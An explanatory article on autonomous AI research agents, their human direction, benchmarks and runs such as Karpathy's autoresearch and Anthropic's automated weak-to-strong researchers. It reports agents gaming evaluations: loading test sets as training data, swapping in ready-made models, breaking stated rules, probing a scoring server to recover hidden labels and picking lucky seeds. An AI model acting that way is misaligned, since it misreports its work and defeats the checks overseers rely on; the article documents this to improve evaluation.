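# Autonomous AI research agents: how much human direction they need and how far their results can be trusted

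## What research agents do and what people still decide

A research agent is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that uses software tools in a loop to carry out steps of a research project without a person approving each one. A user can give it a question, some computing time and a deadline, and get back code, results and a finished paper. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), counts a system as a research agent if it chooses its own next action within at least one stage of the work, rather than having a person direct every step. The survey concentrates on machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data, because experiments in that field run entirely on a computer and an outsider can inspect the code, the runs and the write-up.

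### The stages of a study

One example shows what a machine-learning study involves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a question from an unpublished paper about TabPFN and related models: how to build an alarm that goes off when a model's accuracy has really dropped. These models read a batch of table rows with known answers, then predict one column of new rows from the others. Accuracy can fall with no outward sign when new rows stop resembling the old ones, and the true answers that would reveal the fall often arrive late or never.

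People chose that question, which was the first stage. Next, a researcher reads the literature and learns that older alarms also go off when the data have changed harmlessly, for instance when someone has rescaled a column. The researcher then uses the reading to form hypotheses about which signals inside the model shift when its accuracy falls. After that, the researcher designs experiments, choosing which tables to use, how to simulate a change in the data, and which older alarms to compare against. These choices limit what the results can show, even if the later stages go well.

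Once the code is written, it runs, often for hours on rented graphics processors (GPUs), and the results are analyzed. The researcher then has to decide whether to go on. A weak result may mean that the hypothesis is false, that the test was too small to tell, or that the whole approach won't work and it would be better to return to an earlier decision, which researchers call backtracking. The work is then written up and checked. Checking ranges from rerunning the code to asking whether the comparison was fair.

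The order is less tidy in practice. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026), a practical guide to working with agents, points out that research rarely has a fixed objective from the start. People change the question as results come in.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text, produces text and stops. It keeps no memory from one call to the next and cannot run a program. What makes it an agent is the software around it, called the scaffold or harness. (Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) reserves "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the part that executes the loop, but common use runs the two together.)

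Suppose the job is to train a small model. The scaffold sends the language model its instructions, a list of tools and the history so far. The language model replies with a request in a fixed format, such as a command that starts the training script. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the history and calls the language model again. If the output was an error message, the language model might reply with a request to edit the script. This cycle repeats until the language model reports that the job is finished or a budget runs out. The agent spends much of a long run waiting. Zimmer and colleagues show a session more than eight hours old, with six training runs going in parallel and the agent idle until its next timed check.

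An agent can also start subagents, which each take on one part of the job and report back. Kirgis and colleagues provided a subagent that received only the finished paper and a conference review form, so that it would judge the paper as an outside referee might.

Long runs strain this arrangement because the history keeps growing. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) explains that tool outputs, the model's own reasoning and the user's messages accumulate, while a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, its context window. Recall of details also gets worse as the window fills. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes three remedies. The agent can keep notes in files and reread them. It can hand work to subagents, which may use tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) and return a summary of one or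 two thousand. The scaffold can also use compaction, in which the model summarises the history and the run continues from the summary. A United Nations University report lists compaction among the patterns on which agent systems are converging.

Summaries lose things, though, and Anthropic warns that careless compaction can drop details that only later turn out to matter. A rule from the first day of a project is one such detail. Kirgis and colleagues think compaction partly explains why their agents acknowledged some instructions early on and later ignored them.

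### Directives and interventions

A person starts the agent with a directive, which gives it a question or goal, a budget and some rules. For the TabPFN study, the agent got the question with some technical background, a 120-hour deadline, $3,000 of credit for model calls, additional credit for GPUs, its own virtual computer and access to the open web. Its goal was to produce a paper worthy of a leading conference. The rules included a limit on the paper's length and banned the agent from starting to write in the first 48 hours, unless a subagent judged that the agent had explored enough. A directive can also come from a conversation. In the workflow of Zimmer and colleagues, the agent first asks about scope and measures of success, then drafts a plan, and starts work only when the researcher approves it.

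Anything a person does during the run is an intervention. Kirgis and colleagues list three: they patched a bug that kept crashing the scaffold, added 24 hours when the agents reported unfinished plans, and asked for a more accessible rewrite because the drafts were inscrutable. The bug fix only restored what the agents should have had anyway, but the rewrite request supplied a judgment about the paper that the agents had not made themselves.

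A count of interventions alone can mislead for the same reason. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues had an agent build and publish an iPhone app. People stepped in five times, but they counted only one intervention as unnecessary; the other four resulted from Apple's requirements or flaws in the test set-up. Preparing the scaffold also took about eight person-hours. They recommend recording when, why and how people step in, which seems right because readers can then count the interventions themselves.

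### A scale of human involvement

At one end of the scale, a person approves every step, as when a programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion from a code-completion tool. (By the definition above, this is not yet a research agent.) At the next level, the agent completes a whole task, and the person reads the result and assigns another. Other systems, including Agent Laboratory (2025), finish an entire stage, such as the literature review, and accept feedback before starting another. With less direction still, the person writes a directive and checks occasionally to correct the agent. Zimmer and colleagues recommend this for large searches, although their longest session ran for over 20 hours without intervention. At the far end, the person writes a directive and has no further contact with the agent until it delivers the paper.

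Several groups have numbered the levels of autonomy, but they define the levels differently. For Zimmer and colleagues, level 4 is the highest, and the researcher still steers and audits. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report by the builders of an open AI model for mathematics and web search, level 4 means working independently towards objectives that people have set, and only level 5 covers agents that also set objectives. In King's *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), level 4 systems formulate their own subsidiary questions within a broad domain. Ding and colleagues require only that the results of one step feed into the next. Ratings can also vary within one scheme. When a second coder rated ten of the systems in that survey from abstracts alone, the two coders agreed on the autonomy level half the time.

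A system's level of autonomy is also a poor guide to its ability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy by the user's role and treats it as a design decision that a developer can change without changing the model or the request. King would report autonomy separately from capability, reliability and scientific significance, because a closely bounded system may make an important discovery while a fully independent one produces trivial or incorrect work.

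The level can also vary within a project. Nine contributors to *ZGCM-1* rated 11 kinds of task and settled on levels from 2 to 4, with more room for agents in operational work than in design. Permissions matter too, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that policymakers track both how much of the work agents do and how much computing power they may devote to experiments without human approval. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) places most systems, as of May 2026, in the human-steered part of its range, where people either lead the work or verify what the AI has done.

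### The human work behind an "autonomous" result

A lot of human work in autonomous research happens before the directive or after the output, though accounts tend to focus on what happens in between. Ding and colleagues examined 24 runnable systems, and 21 had at least one disclosed point of human involvement, such as supplying a topic, a code template or a baseline (an existing method to compare against).

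People's largest contribution is the question, which is also the easiest to overlook. The researchers who wrote the TabPFN question had spent months on the subject. They meant to avoid hinting at promising paths, but in the background they supplied, they named four properties of these models and wrote that an alarm that ignores them "is leaving signal on the table". An agent that had to find the problem itself would have had a harder job.

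When a program scores the agents' work, people still have to build the scoring system. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, April 2026) describes agents that propose and test ideas on their own. But people chose the problem, assembled the test data, removed patterns that would have revealed the answers, tuned the baselines and set up the service that graded each submission. In one of two settings, they also gave every agent its own starting direction.

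People then choose which results to show. Kirgis and colleagues warn that because producing a paper automatically costs little, a developer can submit many, announce the acceptances and never mention the rest. Ding and colleagues found that for 16 of the 24 systems, developers disclosed how they had selected results. That figure is rough, since the study's two coders agreed on this item only 60% of the time, but for a sizeable minority of systems, readers cannot tell whether an output is typical or the best of many.

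### Outcome-gradable and open-ended tasks

How much of this human work a project needs depends heavily on the kind of task. Some tasks are outcome-gradable, meaning that a program can score success as a number, so the agent can try something, read the score and try again. Wen and colleagues use the term for their own problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Suppose the weak model scores 60% on a held-out test (data kept out of development), and the strong model would score 80% if it trained on correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to 75% recovers three quarters of the gap, so it scores 0.75.

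In an open-ended task, the agent has no single number to improve and must decide what evidence would answer the question. The other question Kirgis and colleagues used is open-ended: can one break a language model's persona into separate traits, and measure and control each by changing the model's internal weights? Somebody has to choose the traits, decide how to measure them, and define "separate". Making any of these choices poorly can spoil the study without lowering any score.

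Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, need tasks that are precisely specified and automatically checkable, so they tend to use tasks that can be graded by outcome. Kapoor and colleagues argue that this has a drawback, because any task precise enough to benchmark is also precise enough to optimise for. An agent may even raise its score without achieving what the score was meant to measure, which is known as reward hacking. The two kinds of task are also not perfectly distinct, because an AI reviewer, a language model that judges papers, turns a judgment into a score that an agent can optimise for too.

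### Four senses of trusting a result

"Can we trust it?" covers at least four questions about an agent's paper, and they call for different evidence.

- **Did the work happen as reported?** The failure here is fabrication: experiments that nobody ran, or numbers that no run produced, whether or not the agent meant to deceive. Logs can usually settle it.
- **Is the number reproducible?** Another person who runs the same code on the same data should get the same figure, or close to it.
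- **Does the conclusion follow?** The comparison has to be fair, the test large enough and the claim no wider than the evidence.
- **Does the finding matter?** It should be new and worth knowing, which takes someone who knows the field to judge.

A paper can be reproducible and still draw a conclusion its evidence doesn't support. In the TabPFN study, the agent supplied code for reproducing every result. But after a handful of the model's internal signals failed as alarms, it concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original study and graded the agent's paper, called that step "a huge leap". Rerunning the code would not have exposed the problem, though testing other signals might have.

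### From 2024 to late 2026

Automated science is older than language models. King traces it through the robot scientists Adam and Eve. Adam used laboratory robotics in the 2000s to test its own hypotheses about yeast genes, and Eve did early-stage drug discovery. In machine learning, The AI Scientist of 2024 was among the first systems to go from an idea through code and analysis to a manuscript, starting from a topic and a code template that people supplied. Its 2025 successor did not need code templates. Agent Laboratory, Zochi and AlphaEvolve also appeared in 2025. Zochi, like The AI Scientist, was built to carry a study through to a paper, while AlphaEvolve searches for better programs by testing many variants automatically.

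In 2026 several projects replaced fixed pipelines with general-purpose agents that follow written instructions. In March the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an agent repeatedly modifies the training code of a small language model. Anthropic followed in April with its parallel agents, and later had Claude train other models to reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy. By August Kirgis and colleagues had let agents work for six days on questions from unpublished papers. In November *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* described the leading developers as moving rapidly towards agents with high autonomy and broad permissions.

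## Benchmarks with automatic scores

A benchmark of tasks that can be graded by outcome puts the agent in a fixed environment, usually an isolated virtual computer with some tools installed. The agent has a baseline to beat, a limit on time and money, and a rule about what to submit. When it finishes, a grading program runs the submission and gives it a numerical score.

### What people do before the agent starts

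In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built their tasks from five papers that had won recognition at 2025 conferences. They started with 1,387 papers, used a language model and simple filters to discard those without public code or with heavy computing needs, and picked five by hand from the remaining 90. For each paper, they kept the data, the scoring scripts and the older methods used for comparison, but deleted the paper's own method. They temporarily restored that method to check that it roughly reproduced the published scores, and searched the starter code for leftover hints.

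So people have already chosen the question, the data, the measure of success and the methods to beat. They also know that the question has an answer, because every task comes from a paper whose method beat the baseline, whereas a researcher with a new question doesn't know whether it has one.

Earlier benchmarks divided the work in other ways. In MLE-bench (2024), agents enter 75 past data-science competitions from the site Kaggle. RE-Bench gives agents and human experts seven research-engineering problems to work on under time limits. In CORE-Bench, the agent receives the code and data of a published study and has to reproduce its results. This skill is useful for checking other people's numbers, but the original researchers have already designed the study.

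RE-Bench and MLE-bench are now mostly of historical interest. Training data may include the answers to old Kaggle contests, and the top agents on benchmarks of this kind often tie. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) re-scored released runs from eight agent benchmarks and traced many of the ties to the scoring. On ALE-Bench, for example, the ten best agents have different contest scores but all tie when graded only on whether they beat the median human, so a tie at the top may hide large differences. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

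### Matching a method the agent has not seen

The main ResearchGym agent, tested in early 2026, ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 and had 12 hours, $10 of model calls and one GPU. It could search the web only for material from before October 2024, and the researchers blocked 160 web addresses connected with the five papers. The tasks contained 39 sub-tasks, which usually applied the same method to different datasets. Each task had one main sub-task. The agent tried each task three times.

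It beat the best supplied baseline on the main sub-task in one of 15 attempts. It got a valid result on the main sub-task 80% of the time, but completed only 26.5% of all sub-tasks on average. The table shows scores on the main sub-tasks, where higher is always better. Failed attempts lower the means.

| Task | Supplied baseline | Agent's mean | Agent's best | Withheld method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
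| Learning new categories without forgetting old ones (accuracy, %) | 86.8 | 30.8 | 80.4 | 88.0 |
| Splitting materials-science text into units for a model (macro-F1, %) | 84.4 | 14.0 | 41.9 | 85.4 |
| Finding the text that matches an image (recall, %) | 60.7 | 37.4 | 59.0 | 63.4 |
| Explaining predictions from time series, first measure | 0.448 | 0.329 | 0.589 | 0.463 |
| Explaining predictions from time series, second measure | 0.573 | 0.337 | 0.525 | 0.602 |
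| Generating practice data for trial-and-error learning (return) | 3,395 | 580 | 1,407 | 4,102 |

The agent succeeded only on the time-series task, where it outperformed even the withheld method. Garikaparthi and colleagues report an 11.5% improvement over the baseline, but this is an average of the two measures in the table. The agent was 31% above the baseline on the first measure and 8% below it on the second.

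The summary measure makes some failures look better than they were. The researchers divide the agent's score by the withheld method's, and the best attempt at learning new categories gets 0.94, even though it did worse than a baseline whose code the agent had been given.

To test whether the agent lacked ideas or couldn't carry them out, the researchers gave it a short description of each withheld method's central idea. It still didn't beat the baselines. In the trial-and-error task, its plan showed that it had understood the hint, but its program never generated any practice data, and it finished with a return of 71 against the published 4,102. The researchers conclude that execution limited the agent more than a lack of ideas did. The hint may have helped somewhat, because the share of completed sub-tasks rose to 56.2%, but with so few runs that could be luck.

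More time didn't help either. Progress usually levelled off after about nine hours, and when the researchers resumed the best run on each task with another 12 hours and $10, the agent spent much of the extra time on retries. A tool for running experiments in parallel made matters worse. In one case the agent launched three training jobs, took their empty logs as a sign that they had failed, and cancelled all three after 52 minutes.

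Two commercial agents with twice the budget had similar trouble. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, averaged 62% of the withheld methods' scores, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 24%. Neither beat the supplied baseline's average score on any of the five main sub-tasks.

All of these models date from 2025, and a rerun of ResearchGym with today's models would be hard to interpret, since they may have been trained on the five papers. The nearest substitute is InnovationEval, a test from the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how agents tried to match a single recent technique that they had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Recent frontier models achieved at best 15% of the technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. One technique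 is weak evidence for a general conclusion, but the poor result on a larger budget suggests that a shortage of computing power wasn't the only thing limiting agents on ResearchGym.

The InnovationEval and ResearchGym figures aren't on the same scale, because InnovationEval measures how much of the human *improvement* an agent recovers. On that measure, the 0.94 run in ResearchGym would score well below zero.

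FrontierML, which the startup Synthetic Sciences presented on 19 November 2026, gives agents more of the research to do. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), the benchmark has 25 machine-learning challenges, and agents get 12 hours on each with access to Nvidia H100 data-centre GPUs. One challenge is to pre-train a language model without backpropagation, the usual way of working out how to adjust a network's weights. The agents can't see the criteria for the final test. They have to devise their own measures of progress, run experiments and decide how far to trust the results.

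None of the five models reached the high-performance level on any challenge. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, with an average normalised score of 0.523, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. This average is more useful for ranking the models than for judging how close they came to a good researcher. The models date from late 2026, so their results are harder to attribute to old technology than those in ResearchGym. Synthetic Sciences released 15 of the challenges with full records of what the agents did, so others can check why they fell short.

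### Training a small model in ten hours

Agents have a better chance with more familiar work such as post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do this work. The agent gets a small raw model, one H100 GPU, ten hours and a target test, for example in mathematics or programming. It gets no starter code or training data, so it has to find or make the data and write the whole training program. A full evaluation pairs each of four small models with each of seven target tests, which makes 28 runs.

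In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make a small Google model better at writing Python functions. It found a public dataset, wrote a filter to remove examples that resembled the test questions, and started training on about 203,000 examples. The training timed out after nearly six hours, when it was 38% complete. With under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a problem with a missing file, and got a model that solved 29% of the test questions. A last round of training raised this to 37%. The original model had solved none. The calls to Claude cost $4.62.

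In the March 2026 paper, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The official versions of the same small models, which their developers had post-trained, averaged 51.1%. Each test's weight in the average is proportional to 1/(official score − raw score), so a test counts for more when official post-training raises the score less. This gives 1/(29.2 − 1.7) for competition mathematics and 1/(85.0 − 1.5) for function calling, in which a model must write a correct request to a piece of software. A point in mathematics therefore counts about three times as much as a point in function calling.

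The agent's score of 23.2% is about three times the raw models' 7.5%, but raw models often fail because they answer in the wrong format. When Rank and colleagues gave the raw models a few worked examples in the prompt, without training them, they scored 18.1%. Only some of the agents scored higher than that.

Agents sometimes beat professional developers on individual benchmarks. One agent raised a Google model's function-calling score to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version. That is a strong result for ten hours on one GPU, but Google was building a model for general use, while the agent could sacrifice other abilities to do well on one test. The agent's function-calling scores also varied greatly between runs.

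Scores on PostTrainBench have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%. By 24 April 2026, the benchmark's website ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) compares more recent agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The website also has entries marked "Reprompted" for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Some agents stop well before their ten hours are up, and in these runs a person told the agent to continue each time it stopped. This takes seconds, but it breaks the rule against interacting with the agent in Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* description. It also means that the person, rather than the agent, judges that the work could still improve. Listing these runs separately is right because their scores overstate what the model does alone, though scores without reprompting may understate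 what a model can do in ten hours.

Scores also depend on the scaffold. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% in OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7% in the open-source OpenCode, although the choice of scaffold made almost no difference for Claude Opus 4.5. Developers have since improved results by adding structure around the model. One such system, AutoTrainess, gives the agent interfaces that, as *TrainExplorer* notes, build in human expertise about training. A higher score with that scaffold is useful to anyone who wants a better small model, but it is partly due to that human expertise.

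### Varied attempts

Agents in both ResearchGym and PostTrainBench explored fewer approaches than they were free to. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 ResearchGym runs on the task of learning new categories and found the same recipe every time under different names. The agents tended to settle early on one approach, often one resembling the baseline code, and adjust it. On PostTrainBench, every agent defaulted to supervised fine-tuning (training the model on examples of good answers) and put its effort into the data and settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was an exception in that it tried reinforcement learning (training by reward) on a third of its tasks.

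Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, tried to measure whether this costs anything. They gave agents eight research problems, such as protecting the privacy of training data, each with a working codebase and a classic method to improve on. After every attempt they converted the agent's code into a list of numbers, using a model that places programs with the same logic close together even if the variable names differ. They then took the average of all these points and calculated how far the attempts lay from it:

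*D* = (1/*n*) Σ ‖*e*ₜ − *ē*‖

Here *e*ₜ is the point for attempt *t*, *ē* is the average point and *n* is the number of attempts that produced valid code. A large *D* means the agent tried quite different programs. Agents designed to search broadly had higher *D* and performed better, and on several tasks greater diversity was associated with greater improvement.

That fits the repetitive failures in ResearchGym, but it doesn't show that variety causes success. A more capable agent may just get more kinds of program working. There is also a statistical problem, because Zou and colleagues define performance as the best result on the held-out test across all attempts. Widely scattered results tend to include a higher best score, even if their average is no higher. In real research, someone has to choose the good attempt without seeing the held-out answers.

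### From a high score to research ability

An agent that earns a high score on these tests can write and debug a training program, recover from crashes and plan around a deadline, skills that should carry over to most machine-learning research. But contamination, in which answers reach the agent or its model through training or during the run, makes it uncertain whether an agent earned its score and has these skills.

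Some rule violations on PostTrainBench were blatant. MiniMax M2.5 loaded an entire science test as training data and repeated it ten times. Claude Opus 4.6 copied programming questions and renamed the functions. After several failures, Kimi K2.5 submitted a ready-made assistant model instead of one it had trained. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early on that it wasn't allowed to generate data with OpenAI's models, then did so hours later, perhaps because the rule had dropped out of its context window.

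An AI judge looks for contamination and swapped models, and a run it flags receives the raw model's score. Missed cheating therefore pushes the average up, while detected cheating pulls it below what the agent could have achieved honestly. The resulting number mixes skill with obedience. (Reward hacking becomes a larger problem in long runs, where an agent has more time to find a loophole.)

Information can also leak between runs. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes agents that had to discover hidden rules by experiment. When old logs were visible, some agents tried to read about previous attempts. Consulting earlier work is sensible in a laboratory, but here it meant the runs were no longer independent, so ARIA now isolates each run from the others.

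Even without cheating, an agent can get a misleading score if it repeatedly uses the same validation data to compare versions of its method, because the method may end up suiting those examples and few others. Bespoke Labs designed its AutoResearchExam benchmark partly because existing tests may not distinguish this overfitting from real progress.

Developers can do something similar when they train the model. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) presents a way to generate many executable post-training tasks for a model to attempt and learn from. This may well produce agents that are better at post-training, but it also makes a high PostTrainBench score weaker evidence of ability at other kinds of research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give this sort of training as one reason why AI systems do better on benchmarks than their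 effect on real work would suggest.

Even a clean score doesn't measure the open-ended decisions in research. Kirgis and colleagues argue that an agent can't make these decisions by optimizing a metric. A benchmark can leave some of them to the agent, as FrontierML does by hiding its final criteria. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) goes further and replaces the fixed metric with AI reviewers, whose own judgments need checking.

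Low scores also need careful interpretation. An agent that fails ResearchGym because it waits on a dead training job may have had a good idea, and might succeed with a better scaffold. The failure is still evidence against leaving that agent alone for 12 hours, but it is weaker evidence about what the same model could contribute with a person watching the logs.

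## Long research runs aimed at a single metric

Most of the benchmark runs described so far end within twelve hours and are mainly meant to compare agents. Other projects leave an agent or a team of agents working for days to improve a single metric because somebody wants a better result. In that time, an agent can run hundreds or even thousands of experiments, far more than most people would have the patience for. Each experiment is also a chance to score well by luck or through a loophole, so the final score needs a lot of checking.

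### Karpathy's autoresearch

Autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, is about as simple as such a project can be. Only three of its files matter. One prepares the data and computes the score, and it stays fixed. Another holds a small language model and the code that trains it, and the agent edits this one. The last is a page of written instructions, which the person edits. The agent then works in a loop:

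1. It changes something in the training code, such as the size of the model or how fast it learns.
2. It trains the model for exactly five minutes.
3. It reads the validation loss, which here is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it has not trained on. Lower is better.
4. If the loss has fallen, it keeps the change. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version.
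5. It starts again with another change.

Giving every training run the same five minutes makes very different changes comparable. A larger model trains on less text in that time, so it reaches a lower loss only if its size more than makes up for the reduced training.

In the best-known run, Fortune (2026) reported, the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model. According to Blockchain News' *Karpathy’s Autoresearch Boosts Nanochat Training* (2026), which paraphrases Karpathy's post, this cut "time to GPT-2" from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or about 11%. "Time to GPT-2" is how long a machine with eight H100 GPUs takes to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on a measure that nanochat's *Leaderboard* describes as combining 22 tests.

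The 11% gain is more believable than 20 accepted changes alone would be, because Karpathy tested it on a larger model. The agent had tuned a 12-layer model, and he tested a 24-layer one, using a different measure from the one the agent had been lowering. If the agent had only found quirks of the small model, most of the gain should have disappeared.

Before another round, Karpathy also edited the instructions to point the agent to modded-nanogpt, a public project in which people compete to train a small model quickly, for inspiration. The agent produced changes to the model's structure as well as new settings, and the time fell again, to 1.65 hours. Adding such an instruction takes a minute, but the person has to know where to find good ideas.

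### How luck can look like progress

An agent that keeps every change that lowers the loss will sometimes keep a useless one, because training involves chance. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, can determine the model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data, so a different seed gives a slightly different score. The best score from many experiments therefore includes some luck along with any real gain, which is called selection noise.

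Suppose an agent tries changes that have no effect. The model's true accuracy is 70%, and scores vary from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 runs will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, or roughly 70.8%. The best of 100 will be about 2.5 standard deviations above it, or roughly 71.3%. The agent seems to have gained more than a point, and the apparent gain keeps growing as it tries more changes. If somebody retrains the winning version with a new seed, the expected score is 70%.

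Averaging several runs of each version reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With eight runs per version, the noise in each average shrinks by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, and the best of 100 useless changes still comes out about 0.4 points ahead. Getting an unbiased figure requires rerunning the winner and ignoring the scores used to select it.

Real searches also find useful changes. Luck is most misleading when the real gains are small compared with the noise, as they usually are on problems people have worked on for a long time.

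### Anthropic's automated researchers

The Anthropic study of April 2026 is the fullest account of a long run on a research problem. Its problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, stands in for one that people may face later, when they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The strong model, or student, learns from labels supplied by the weak one, its teacher, and some of those labels are wrong. Wen and colleagues scored each method by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

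PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. With a teacher at 60% and a ceiling of 80%, as in the earlier example, a student at 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23 and a student at 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. A student at 58%, which is worse than its teacher, has a PGR of −0.1. Luck affects PGR more when the gap between teacher and ceiling is small. If the ceiling were 64%, one percentage point of luck would move the PGR by 0.25.

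In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the student had four billion, small enough for each training run to take under two hours. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel on separate, isolated computers. They posted findings to a shared forum and exchanged code. The correct answers stayed on a separate server, so an agent had to submit its student's predictions to get a PGR. It could do this any number of times.

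After five days and 800 agent-hours, the best method scored 0.97. The run cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

Many of the methods are fairly easy to follow. One, with a PGR of 0.75, compared the strong model's internal representations of the training examples. The teacher's label for an example was more likely to be right if similar examples had the same label, so the agent ranked the examples partly by this agreement and trained on the top half. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated how likely the teacher was to be wrong about each example and adjusted the labels accordingly. Wen and colleagues had expected several of the successful directions to fail. They spent far less time understanding and verifying the methods than they would have needed to invent them.

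The human score was 0.23. Two of the study's authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, so the score is a reasonable estimate of what those methods can do when competent researchers tune them, but not of what two researchers could have invented. The agents started with working versions of the baselines, could try anything they liked, and worked for 800 hours, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would work for 112.

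Wen and colleagues conclude that the agents "outperform human researchers", a broader claim than this comparison supports. Still, the agents were good value. At $150 an hour, $18,000 would pay for 120 hours of a researcher's time, about as many as the two authors would have spent under those assumptions.

### Which kinds of direction helped

Wen and colleagues set up the problem and its scoring, and also tested whether giving the agents different starting points helped. Each of the nine agents on the directed team got its own deliberately vague suggestion, such as using tools that examine a model's internals or changing how much weight each training example gets. The undirected team got no suggestions.

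The directed team improved faster and finished higher. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the undirected team reached almost three times the human score, which works out to a little under 0.69. The directed team reached 0.97.

To see why, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of 11 families, such as filtering the data or self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They then measured how evenly the agents were spread, using Shannon entropy:

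*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of agents working in each family. *H* is 0 if all nine agents are in the same family and about 3.2 if each is in a different one. *H* soon fell in the undirected team, as the agents concentrated on self-training and a few other approaches. The starting suggestions largely prevented this.

FML-bench found only a correlation between varied attempts and good results. Here the researchers imposed the variety themselves, which is better evidence that it helps. But they ran only one team of nine under each condition, and two teams with identical instructions might also have had noticeably different results, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

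More detailed guidance lowered performance. In one version, Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance for the agents to carry out. The ideas clustered in a few areas, and many that sounded principled didn't work. In another, the agents had to follow a fixed sequence: propose ideas, plan, write code, run a small test, train in full, analyse and repeat. This lowered performance because it led agents to run full experiments when a test that needed little compute could have shown that the hypothesis was wrong. Without a fixed sequence, they tended to run that test first.

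Wen and colleagues drew these two lessons from development runs and did not confirm them at full scale. The lessons also seem to conflict with results from AutoTrainess, the post-training system that improved with added structure. The results may differ because post-training has well-known steps worth prescribing, whereas nobody knew in advance which steps would solve the weak-to-strong problem.

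### Loopholes in a protected test

The researchers had worked hard to make their tests difficult to cheat on, but the agents still found several ways none of them had predicted to raise the score without solving the problem.

Some agents exploited shortcuts in the data. In the mathematics task, the student had to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it could ignore the teacher. In the programming task, agents worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which of these models tended to be right. They also wrote tests and ran the solutions, which gives the correct labels without any learning from a weak teacher.

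The scoring server created other loopholes. An agent could change its prediction for one example, leave the rest alone and see whether the PGR rose. If it did, the new label was correct. The agents used this method to recover the labels of the five examples they were least sure about.

Agents also exploited random variation in scores. In the most extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that happened to score best, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test data had in effect become a validation set, because each submission returned a score on it.

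The researchers found that limiting the number of submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions across hundreds of hours. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the task, so these tricks don't explain the 0.97. Seed-picking is harder to rule out completely, because choosing a good method can't be cleanly separated from choosing a lucky run of it. The methods' performance on data not used in the search is more useful evidence.

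### Uneven transfer

Wen and colleagues took two of the methods the agents had developed on chat data and applied them to mathematics and programming. They let themselves retune the settings but not change the methods.

| Method | Chat preferences | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | not given here | 0.75 | below 0 |

The best method's success therefore wasn't just luck on one chat dataset, since such luck wouldn't produce a score of 0.94 in mathematics. Even its programming score was about twice the human baseline. The second method relied heavily on the strong model's own guesses, which are much less accurate for code, and the student performed worse than its teacher.

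A test at production scale was less successful. The researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, and performance improved by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls the method they tested the agents' "most effective method", but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-adjusting method that had scored 0.78. Nobody has reported a production test of the method that scored 0.97.

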